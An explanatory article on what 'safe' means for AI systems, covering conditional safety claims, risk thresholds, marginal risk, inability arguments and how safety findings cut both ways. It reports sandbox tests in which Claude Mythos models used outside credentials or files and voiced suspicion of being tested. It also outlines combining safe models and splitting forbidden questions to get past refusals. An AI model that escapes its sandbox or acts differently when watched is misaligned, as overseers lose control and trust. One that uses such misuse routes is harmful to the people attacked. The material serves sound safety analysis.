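# Whether AI systems are safe outright or only under conditions of use, and how safety findings are published

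## What do people mean when they call an AI system safe?

People who call an AI system safe usually mean that the risk of harm from using it is low enough to accept. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about which harms count, who decides how much risk is acceptable, and whether a claim of safety has to cover deliberate misuse. Developers often call a system safe based on having certain protections in place and certain users kept out, so the claim holds only under those conditions.

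In November 2026, for example, the US developer Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. These safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that sort requests by type. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block the writing of attack code, penetration testing (trial attacks that look for holes in a computer system) and most biology research tasks, and that another Claude model answers instead. OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases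 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "made safe for general use" and warned that, without safeguards, misuse of its abilities could do serious damage. The underlying model is the same with or without safeguards, so its properties alone cannot determine whether it is safe.

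### Acceptable risk

Engineers who work on the safety of things like cars, aircraft and power stations mostly use "safe" in a relative sense. Habli (2025) applies this sense to AI in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defining safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The idea goes back at least to William Lowrance's 1976 book on acceptable risk, and it rests on the assumption that complex technologies are rarely safe in an absolute sense. Risk here means the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, so a severe harm may be acceptable if it is rare enough, as may a common harm if it is minor.

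The word "unacceptable" implies a threshold, which measurement cannot set. An engineer can estimate that a machine will kill one person in a million each year, but deciding whether that is too many is a value judgement. Habli wants the people who bear the risk, or their representatives, to help make that judgement. Nuclear power had explicit numerical thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recount that Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer and later a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly what people accept in routine living. Engineers also grade protective functions by how often they may fail when needed: between 1 and 10 times in 100 at the lowest grade, and between 1 and 10 times in 100,000 at the highest. For AI, Khlaaf and Myers West find no thresholds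 that legislatures or the public have agreed on.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Help Net Security reports the company's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before. The number of blocked requests measures how often the filters get in customers' way, but not how likely or how severe the harm that gets past them is.

Safety also depends on the setting. Suppose a model gives a wrong drug dose in one answer out of 10,000. In a hospital where a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 99 errors in 100, a wrong dose reaches a patient in one answer out of a million. Where nobody checks, the same model's risk is a hundred times higher, at one in 10,000. This is why Habli calls safety a property of the whole system. He counts social pressures as part of the context, such as a staff shortage that leads a hospital to rely on technology.

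General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because their developers often avoid naming a specific purpose. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast these models with aircraft, which regulators approve by checking a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements. No test exists for vehicles in general.

### Model, system and deployment

Much confusion comes from using one word for a model, a system and a deployment. A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns inputs into outputs. A system is a model plus what the developer builds around it, such as classifiers, monitoring and account rules. A deployment is a system used by particular people for particular tasks. Fable and Mythos are the same model in two different systems. There is also a third route to that model. According to Help Net Security, Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber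 vetting programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses and tracks the repairs.

Safeguards, the measures that make misuse harder, can be applied at different layers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to remove a dangerous ability, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. At the system level, the developer can monitor for suspicious use and restrict access to vetted people. Someone who stole the model's parameters would get a model with its refusal training but could run it without the monitoring and access restrictions, so the plan also includes security against theft. It adds measures outside the system too, such as quickly repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

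### Four sources of harm

Shah and colleagues group the ways in which AI can lead to harm by what drives them, since the driver largely determines the remedy.

- Misuse: a user deliberately has the system do harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker might get its help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human checking although it knows them to be wrong.
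- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line that needed maintenance and cause a blackout.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and no change to a single one of them would have prevented it. An example from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is the erosion of democratic institutions through widespread misinformation.

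These categories can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters. The distinction between them also depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues stretch to cover a bias that the system has merely absorbed in training.

Fable's filters address the first of these. Judging them requires a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, with what skill and resources, and by what route. Vetting customers does little about a system that oversteps its limits unprompted, so Anthropic tested for that separately. It ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), most of which could be solved only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but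 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, which Anthropic concedes makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### How far the word reaches

Traditional safety engineering would have left out part of that list, because its core harms are death, injury, severe psychological damage, and damage to property or the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safe" has since widened. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who described in 2016 how the meanings of words for harm broaden over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It came to include the behaviour of adults at work, which Haslam calls horizontal creep (extension to new kinds of case),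 and unrepeated or unintended acts, which he calls vertical creep (extension to milder cases). In AI, Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep towards biased hiring decisions and human extinction, and vertical creep towards low mood and emotional dependence on chatbots.

Their evidence is a selection of government papers, research articles and mission statements. It shows that the wide uses exist, but not how common they are or how quickly they spread. Extinction is a late addition to the meaning of "safety" if the history starts with engineering, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the focus on catastrophe to be as old as the phrase "AI safety". So at least part of the apparent creep in meaning comes from two communities using the same word differently.

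Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the broadening of the term "safety" is progress or decline. A broad meaning draws attention to neglected harms and pushes developers to specify which ones they have addressed. But it also makes general improvements in a model's abilities easier to present as improvements in safety. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that the declaration of the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

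Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor a broad definition, on which a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack. They argue that this definition explains what unites work as different as philosophy about power-seeking machines and software that detects abnormal inputs. They also argue that it removes an excuse for funders and governments to ignore useful research because it carries another label. It still excludes some topics, such as whether people who use AI to exercise power do so legitimately. Because the definition applies to research projects, a person who accepts it still needs a threshold and a context before calling any particular system safe.

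*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) limits safety to unintended harm and treats intentional attacks as a matter of security. It uses the example of a message sent over a noisy line to show that the two problems look alike but need different tools. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that the receiver can detect accidental errors. But an attacker who alters the text can compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against deliberate changes requires a secret key.

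*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes a different distinction, in which safety protects the outside world from the system and security protects the system from outsiders. It also argues that accidents follow fairly stable frequencies, so past data can help to predict them. An attacker, however, looks for the weakest spot, and a failure that would occur by chance once in a million uses may occur every time for someone who knows how to trigger it. The average failure rate among ordinary users is therefore poor evidence of how often a system will fail with hostile ones.

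These definitions classify misuse differently. Suppose a person asks a model, in plain words, for help with a crime and gets it. The harm is intentional, which suggests a security problem under Lin and colleagues' division of the field. But their formal definition of security concerns attacks on the system's own data, algorithms and operations, and this person has attacked none of them. Under Qi and colleagues' criterion, the harm is a safety problem caused by an adversary, because the victim is outside the system. The engineering definition, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, can include such a case regardless of intention. A company that calls a model safe for general use because of its safeguards against misuse is clearly using the word in this wider sense.

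Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, make a different complaint, that AI developers confuse safety with a system's intent. They say developers ask whether a model pursues the goals it was meant to have, or whether it has abilities that somebody might abuse, whereas a safety engineer asks what hazards a system creates in a stated use, including when it does what its makers wanted. They are most concerned about military uses, where a vague assurance of safety might be accepted in place of established standards. They also object that, without public thresholds, the companies decide for everyone how much risk is tolerable.

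The charge about intent is only partly fair to Google DeepMind. Shah and colleagues count misalignment as a risk because it leads to harm, and they ask for concrete accounts of how misuse would cause damage. The objection about thresholds is stronger. DeepMind's thresholds are levels of capability tied to test scores, and no public has agreed to an amount of harm that corresponds to them. Shah and colleagues say that trial attacks can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

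### Findings that cut both ways

The results of such tests are safety findings, as is any other result about a system's dangers, weaknesses or protections, including incident reports. Many of these findings, like the abilities they describe, are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. For example, Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix weaknesses in its Firefox browser, and an attacker would value the same ability.

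A developer can use a finding about a weakness to see what to repair, and an attacker can use it to see where to look. Which of them gains more depends partly on who acts first, and the time available can be short. Axios reported that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for an already disclosed weakness in the core of Windows. The maker of ordinary software can patch a flaw like that, but there may be no ready fix for a weakness in a model's refusal training.

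In DeepMind's testing plan, Shah and colleagues suggest giving internal testers extra help, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real adversary may put in far more effort than the testers do. Publishing the same details would give outsiders part of that help. Lin and colleagues note more generally that openness can help people debug and trust a system but can also expose its vulnerabilities. If a developer's safety argument assumes that attackers do not know how the system's filters work, publishing those details makes that assumption false, and the developer has to make the argument again for attackers who do know.

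## How is safety under stated conditions defined?

Engineers who argue that a system is safe usually write the conditions into the claim. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) quote in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, asks for evidence that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". AI developers have no agreed equivalent. The schematic definition below is a new one, though its parts are common in the literature:

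> A system is safe relative to a set of conditions C if its expected harm stays at or below a threshold T whenever C holds.

Expected harm is the likelihood of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for tracking AI risk over time, measures risk as expected harm over a stated period.

The stated conditions, C, cover the uses, the users and their resources, the safeguards, the surroundings and the period. For a hospital assistant, C might be that the system suggests doses for adult patients (use), qualified doctors operate it (users), a pharmacist checks every dose (safeguard), the ward is fully staffed (surroundings), and these conditions apply until the model is next updated (period).

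The word "whenever" means that expected harm must stay within T in every situation that fits C, not just on average. Suppose a system causes harm in 2% of sessions with hostile users and never with anyone else. If one session in 100 is hostile, the average rate of harm is 0.02%. If the developer then signed up enough harmless customers that only one session in 1,000 was hostile, the average would fall to 0.002%, but hostile users would still succeed in 2% of their sessions.

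### From weak claims to strong ones

Claims of conditional safety can be ranked by how many situations C takes in:

1. Safe in intended use: people use the system for its stated purpose and follow the instructions.
2. Safe under foreseeable misuse: C also takes in uses outside that purpose that the developer could reasonably have expected (the law has its own version of this idea), such as patients consulting an assistant built for doctors.
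3. Safe against a named class of attacker: C also takes in people who are trying to cause harm, up to a stated level of skill and resources.
4. Safe against anyone: C puts no limit on who the users are or what they attempt.

Each step adds situations to C and removes none. A system that stays within T in every situation of the larger set also does so in the smaller one, so a claim further down the list implies all those above it, but not the reverse. Widening C therefore strengthens the claim, as long as T stays the same, and every extra "only if" weakens it. The implication holds only because the steps are cumulative. A system with excellent defences against criminals might still give wrong doses to a careful doctor, and it would then fail even the first claim.

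The third claim depends on specifying the attacker precisely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sorts attackers into classes of rising capability, labelled OC1 to OC3, and pairs each with a target and a method. In one scenario, an OC1 attacker sends deceptive emails, and in another, an OC3 group holds a small company's data to ransom. Evidence that a system is safe in the first scenario does not show that it is safe in the second.

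In *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, Crawford (2023) proposed a similar scale for technologies in general. It starts with technologies that nobody can use safely. It then moves to those that are safe only in very careful hands, such as airliners, and those that are safe unless someone is reckless or malicious, such as cars. It ends with technologies that nobody can use to do serious harm, including anything that passengers may take aboard an aircraft. Two people can disagree about whether AI is safe and both be right, if one is thinking of trained professionals and the other of a terrorist. Crawford puts recklessness and malice on the same level but concedes that they may need separate scales. They probably do for AI, because attackers seek out rare failures.

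### When the conditions fail

A claim of conditional safety can be true of a system whose overall risk is high, because conditions sometimes fail. Suppose that C holds 99% of the time, with a 0.01% chance of serious harm on any given day, and that on the remaining 1% of days the chance is 20%. (The numbers are invented.) The total risk is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.0099% + 0.2% ≈ 0.21%

Over 10,000 days, the system would do serious harm about once on the 9,900 days when the conditions held and about 20 times on the other 100. About 95% of the risk therefore comes from the days when the conditions fail, and the total risk is 21 times the figure the developer claims. If T is 0.1%, the system is safe relative to C, but its total risk is about twice the acceptable level. The conditions would have to hold about 99.55% of the time to bring the total within T.

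Perfecting the system's behaviour under C would lower the total only from 0.21% to 0.20%. Halving either the time spent outside C or the harm done there would lower it to about 0.11%. A developer can estimate the harm done outside C only by testing the model without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* looked for tests both with and without safeguards in the reports on seven models and systems, all since superseded, and found the fullest account in OpenAI's o1 report.

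The safety argument itself can fail too. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) write X for a catastrophe and A for the event that the argument against it is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and his co-authors think one in 1,000 is an optimistic figure for the chance of a serious flaw. They cite a statistical estimate that between 1 and 10 biomedical papers in 1,000 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

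Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, an unnoticed error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than estimated as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower. They also accept that nobody can eliminate the possibility of error. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces that possibility, because both arguments would have to be wrong.

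*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and allows for a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment was flawed. That figure is an upper limit on the risk of disaster but a poor estimate of it, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

### Empty conditions and useful ones

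A developer can make the risk under C as small as it likes by defining C to exclude the bad cases. The extreme example is "safe if nobody misuses it". As a claim about misuse, this is true of anything, even nerve gas, because the condition excludes all misuse. The total risk stays the same, because any risk removed from the first term of the sum is added to the second.

A useful condition is specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, an auditor can check that access is limited to "organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has verified", but "responsible users" is too vague. The condition must also be likely to hold, and a developer's own tests are weak evidence of that when people have a motive to break it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got round its safety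 precautions within a day.

Somebody also has to monitor whether the condition still holds. In the example above, suppose each failure lasts ten days because nobody notices it. If monitoring cut this to one day, the system would spend 0.1% of its time outside C, and the total risk would fall from 0.21% to about 0.03%. But monitoring achieves this only if a particular person has the duty and the power to respond, for instance by suspending accounts or withdrawing the system. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies decide the response in advance by defining tiers of expected harm and the measures that apply in each.

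By the end of 2025, companies had made little progress in defining safety under stated conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed their published safety policies and scored every company below 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate in terms outsiders could verify. Only Meta had committed to looking for new kinds of risk after release.

### Precedents in other fields

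Makers of driverless cars specify the conditions of use in an operational design domain, which covers such things as road layout, speed limits and weather. The restriction matters because a car that is extremely safe most of the time could still be dangerous in rain at night, as Scientific American's *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* notes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a design in which the car checks while driving whether it is still inside its domain. If it is not, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules. This design covers both terms of the total-risk sum.

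Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, calls for the same for AI in general, because a general-purpose model has too many possible applications to assess without such a domain. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report a comparable difficulty with a much simpler product, the electric car motor. A car may have one motor for each wheel, a single motor on the rear axle, or some other arrangement, and analysing the motor for every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car.

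Software engineers have a formal version of conditional safety called an assume-guarantee contract. It is a pair (A, G), in which A is what a component may assume about its surroundings and G is how it must behave if the assumption holds. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, treat A, G and the component M as sets of runs, a run being one complete history of inputs and outputs. The component satisfies the contract if

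M ∩ A ⊆ G

Every run of the component (in the set M) that meets the assumption (A) also meets the guarantee (G). Under this formula, some claims are empty. If no run can meet A, then M ∩ A is the empty set, which is a subset of every G, so any component satisfies the contract. Contracts can also be ordered, much like the ranking above. One contract refines another if it assumes less and guarantees more, so it holds "for a larger class of compatible environments" (*Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, 2021).

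Engineers can combine contracts so that one component's guarantee supplies another's assumption. A filter might guarantee that certain requests never reach a model, and engineers could then assume this when arguing that the model is safe. Delahaye and Caillaud also allow guarantees that hold only with a certain probability. If two components each satisfy their contracts 99% of the time, the pair does so at least 98% of the time, and ten such components do so at least about 90% of the time. The proof requires each component to have a separate source of randomness. Two filters that read the same request don't meet this requirement, since a request that gets past one may well get past the other.

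Safety guarantees have to treat attackers differently from chance events. Delahaye and Caillaud distinguish inputs with a known probability distribution from inputs without one, for which the guarantee has to hold whatever the input is. An attacker's choices are inputs of the second kind. Cryptographers also require a guarantee to cover every strategy, but only within stated limits on the attacker. A typical proof specifies what the attacker can observe, which messages they can have encrypted or decrypted, and how much computing power they have. Even the strongest results have conditions. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key, withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power, but only if the key is truly random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. A claim that an AI system is safe against ordinary criminals is less precise, because nobody can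 list every strategy open to them, and their resources grow whenever better tools reach the market.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs of this kind for AI, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the chance that it does not. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over n steps will meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

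Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This answers the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. The argument is persuasive for an aircraft controller, whose surroundings engineers can describe. It helps less with a chatbot, since they concede that a formal rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists such models as a research aim and describes them as hard to build.

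### Absolute and marginal risk

The threshold T can limit either absolute or marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the difference from some baseline. Uplift is marginal risk when the baseline is the risk the same people pose without the system.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours measuring marginal risk, the increase in risk due to AI, for dangers that exist anyway, such as cyberattacks, because the total includes attacks that have nothing to do with AI. For a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, there is no earlier level to subtract. The paper also advises stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

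The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Suppose that, with a new model on the market, the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 2.0%, and that the developer will accept an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points:

| Baseline | Risk at baseline | Increase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 1.0 points | Unacceptable |
| Models available in 2023 | 1.3% | 0.7 points | Unacceptable |
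| Rivals' current models | 1.8% | 0.2 points | Acceptable |

The new model is the same in every row. An absolute limit of 1.5% would forbid the model, but the world had already passed that limit without it.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. If developers always compare with the latest models, small increases in risk add up. Five releases in a row that each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack would all pass, but together they would raise it from 1.0% to 3.0%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and rejects such comparisons for open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator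 to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A rival's dangerous model makes a developer's own less of a problem only if the two are substitutes. A criminal with access to one good enough tool may gain little from a second, provided he knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Accidents are different because the more people use a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, the more people get that advice, whichever company runs it.

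The forum post *marginal risk is bs* dismisses the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to a pathogen laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison is a fair warning about how companies might use the concept, but it does not refute the concept. A second laboratory like this would add almost a full percentage point to the monthly risk, so its marginal risk would be large however careless the first one was.

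A verdict that relies on rivals' models can also change when those models do. If the rivals in the table improved their safeguards, the baseline might fall to 1.2% while the new model kept the total at 2.0%. The new model would then add 0.8 points, and the developer would have to reconsider a release it had already made. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on release day is even less conclusive for an open-weight model, because users can later retrain it in ways that weaken its protections.

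## Can a system be safe whatever its users do?

The strongest claim in the ranking, that a system is safe no matter who uses it, is almost certainly false for a general-purpose system. A system that helps with ordinary work can also help people whose ordinary-looking work serves a harmful end, and it often cannot distinguish them from other users.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers cannot prevent misuse by fixing the model alone. Their reasoning has three steps:

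1. Whether an output does harm depends mostly on its context, especially on what somebody does with it.
2. An attacker can ask for the output and leave out the context.
3. The model therefore cannot tell the harmful request from a harmless one, and it can block the harmful use only by refusing both.

Their main example is phishing, in which a deceptive email gets someone to open a malicious link or file. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A model guaranteed never to write a phishing email would have to refuse to write any emails. Disinformation poses a similar problem, because a propagandist could have a model that never wrote anything false summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context afterwards.

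Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also expect developers to find misuse more easily by reviewing an account's history than by judging each request as it arrives. The reviewer may have hundreds of requests to examine, and the attack itself may by then be evidence of what the user wanted.

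They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. They still consider it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, though not all requests to write emails.

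That last judgement weakens their third step, because it means that a model can usefully reduce harm without telling good requests from bad ones. Let p be the share of malicious requests among all requests of some kind, H the harm done by answering a malicious one, and B the benefit of answering an honest one. Refusing every request of that kind does more good than harm if

pH > (1 − p)B

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 1 unit and H is 100, and that one email request in 1,000 is malicious. Refusing all email requests would prevent 0.1 units of harm per request and lose about 1 unit of benefit. If one request for nude images in 10 were malicious, refusing all of those would prevent 10 units of harm per request and lose only 0.9 units of benefit. The model has equally little information about individual users in both cases.

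Ordinary people also seem more inclined to refuse ambiguous requests on some subjects than on others. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) includes a small user study of seven requests whose wording did not reveal the user's intent. About 14% of participants were inclined to refuse the request related to fraud, 35% the one related to cyberattacks, 66% the one related to bomb-making, and 73% the one related to pornography, which was the highest share for any request. Participants therefore probably considered more than the severity of the possible harm.

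Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting. He argues that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say it is worthwhile to train models to refuse and to test them with trial attacks. They are also partly answering different questions. A car's safety depends on the driver and the road, so nobody can judge it by examining the car alone, but the best place for a seat belt is still in the car. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that assessing the risk of misuse requires a context, but O'Keefe is right that this doesn't determine where to put the safeguards.

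Misalignment is a more serious objection, though more to the title of their essay than to its argument, which is mainly about misuse. A misaligned system can do harm without a bad user or missing context. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits far less often than Mythos 5, and differences between users can hardly explain that. Where a system runs still matters, since it can do less damage from a sandbox it cannot leave.

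The claim that attackers can withhold context holds up best against these objections. A model cannot distinguish two users' intentions from identical wording alone, as *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* also notes. The claim that harm depends on context holds for most misuse, but not for content that is harmful in itself or for misalignment. The weakest claim is that a model has to refuse both users or help both, because it can also give a limited answer that explains a subject without offering practical help in doing harm.

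*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested how models respond to dual-use requests and found that keeping an answer general did not reliably keep it safe. It also grouped prompts in threes to check whether models adjusted to the user's intent. Models handled all three prompts in a group safely less often than their average safety scores suggested.

### Claims that a system lacks the ability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines an inability argument as an argument that AI systems cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. For example, a pocket calculator cannot design a pathogen, no matter who uses it. An inability argument comes closest to a claim of outright safety because it doesn't rely on well-meaning users or working safeguards.

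The evidence comes from a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers. They list the ways in which users, or the system itself, could cause the outcome if nothing restricted them. They then design proxy tasks, which a system should be able to do if it could carry out the real plan. Finally, the developer trains the system to do these tasks and shows that it still fails.

To get from those failures to a claim of inability, the developer needs three further premises:

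- The training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
- The system will remain incapable for the whole deployment period, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.
- The red team is about as good as the system's users at finding ways to cause harm.

Clymer and colleagues put most weight on supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked demonstrations. If a system still fails after seeing how people do a task, it probably cannot do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated. Failure after reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and receives rewards for success, is weaker evidence, because the system may never have succeeded by chance and so had no success to learn from.

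If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The developer also has a conflict of interest. The argument is more convincing the harder the red team tries, but the developer benefits when the team fails. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that builds the best possible attack on its own model may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something dangerous. They would rather have outsiders lead the testing.

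An inability argument has to be made separately for each harm, because evidence that a system can't cause one harm doesn't show that it can't cause another. A system that fails at laboratory tasks may still be able to write a convincing phishing email. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to replace the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes and to argue against each one. The argument fails for some harms, such as email fraud, because any model that can write fluent emails can write fraudulent ones. It works better for harms that require rare skills, but only until models acquire those skills. Anthropic has warned that misuse of Fable 5's abilities could do serious damage without safeguards, which rules out an inability argument for those harms.

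An inability argument that was convincing on release day can fail later if people build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model do things such as plan a long task, run programs and check its own work. Clymer and colleagues consider it unlikely that a red team will find the best scaffolding for any given task. They suggest that developers either argue that improvements in scaffolding will be too small to matter, or monitor those improvements and reassess the system when necessary. The argument can also fail if further training teaches the model the skill it lacked. A developer can control further training as long as it keeps the model's parameters to itself, but not once it has published them.

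Better testing can also undo the claim by finding an ability that the system had all along, even if the developer has left the system unchanged. Clymer and colleagues tie each safety case to a limited deployment window, which the developer could extend only through a new assessment, much as other industries have to renew their safety certificates. So even the inability argument has conditions, though they concern tools, training and time rather than the user's intentions.

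### When safe parts add up to harm

A claim that a system can't do something can fail even without anyone changing or retesting the system, because another company may release a model that supplies what the first one lacks. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that refused malicious requests with weaker models that often complied but did poor work. On 300 test cases, they measured how often the models, alone or in pairs, could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases together, but each succeeded in about 3% or fewer alone.

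The gain was smaller when the weaker model was already fairly good at the task. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of cases by itself and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. The models are old, an AI model wrote the programming questions, and another AI model graded the answers, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the reasoning does not depend on them. One model was safe because it refused and the other because it was incapable, and neither reason held when the two were used together.

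Better refusal training would not have solved the problem, because the capable model contributed only harmless work and its developer would have found nothing wrong in its outputs. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to check how their own systems interact, but a developer can hardly test its model against every other model, let alone those that do not exist yet. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model while it is in use, since any new release by anyone could create new risks.

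The same problem arises within a single system when a user can combine its answers to several ordinary questions into an answer it would have refused to give. Privacy researchers encountered an earlier version of this problem when they found that removing names from a database did not make people anonymous, because a combination of other details could still identify them.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of answers helps by looking at the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

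leakage = p₂ × log₂(p₂ / p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the attacker's confidence before and after using the system. If that confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.03 bits because the attacker still has little idea what the answer is.

This measure shows how small leaks add up. If each answer leaks at most ε bits on average, k answers can leak up to kε bits, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another in certain ways. For example, if ε is 0.05, 20 answers could leak a whole bit even without the extra amount, and a filter that judges each answer separately could accept them all.

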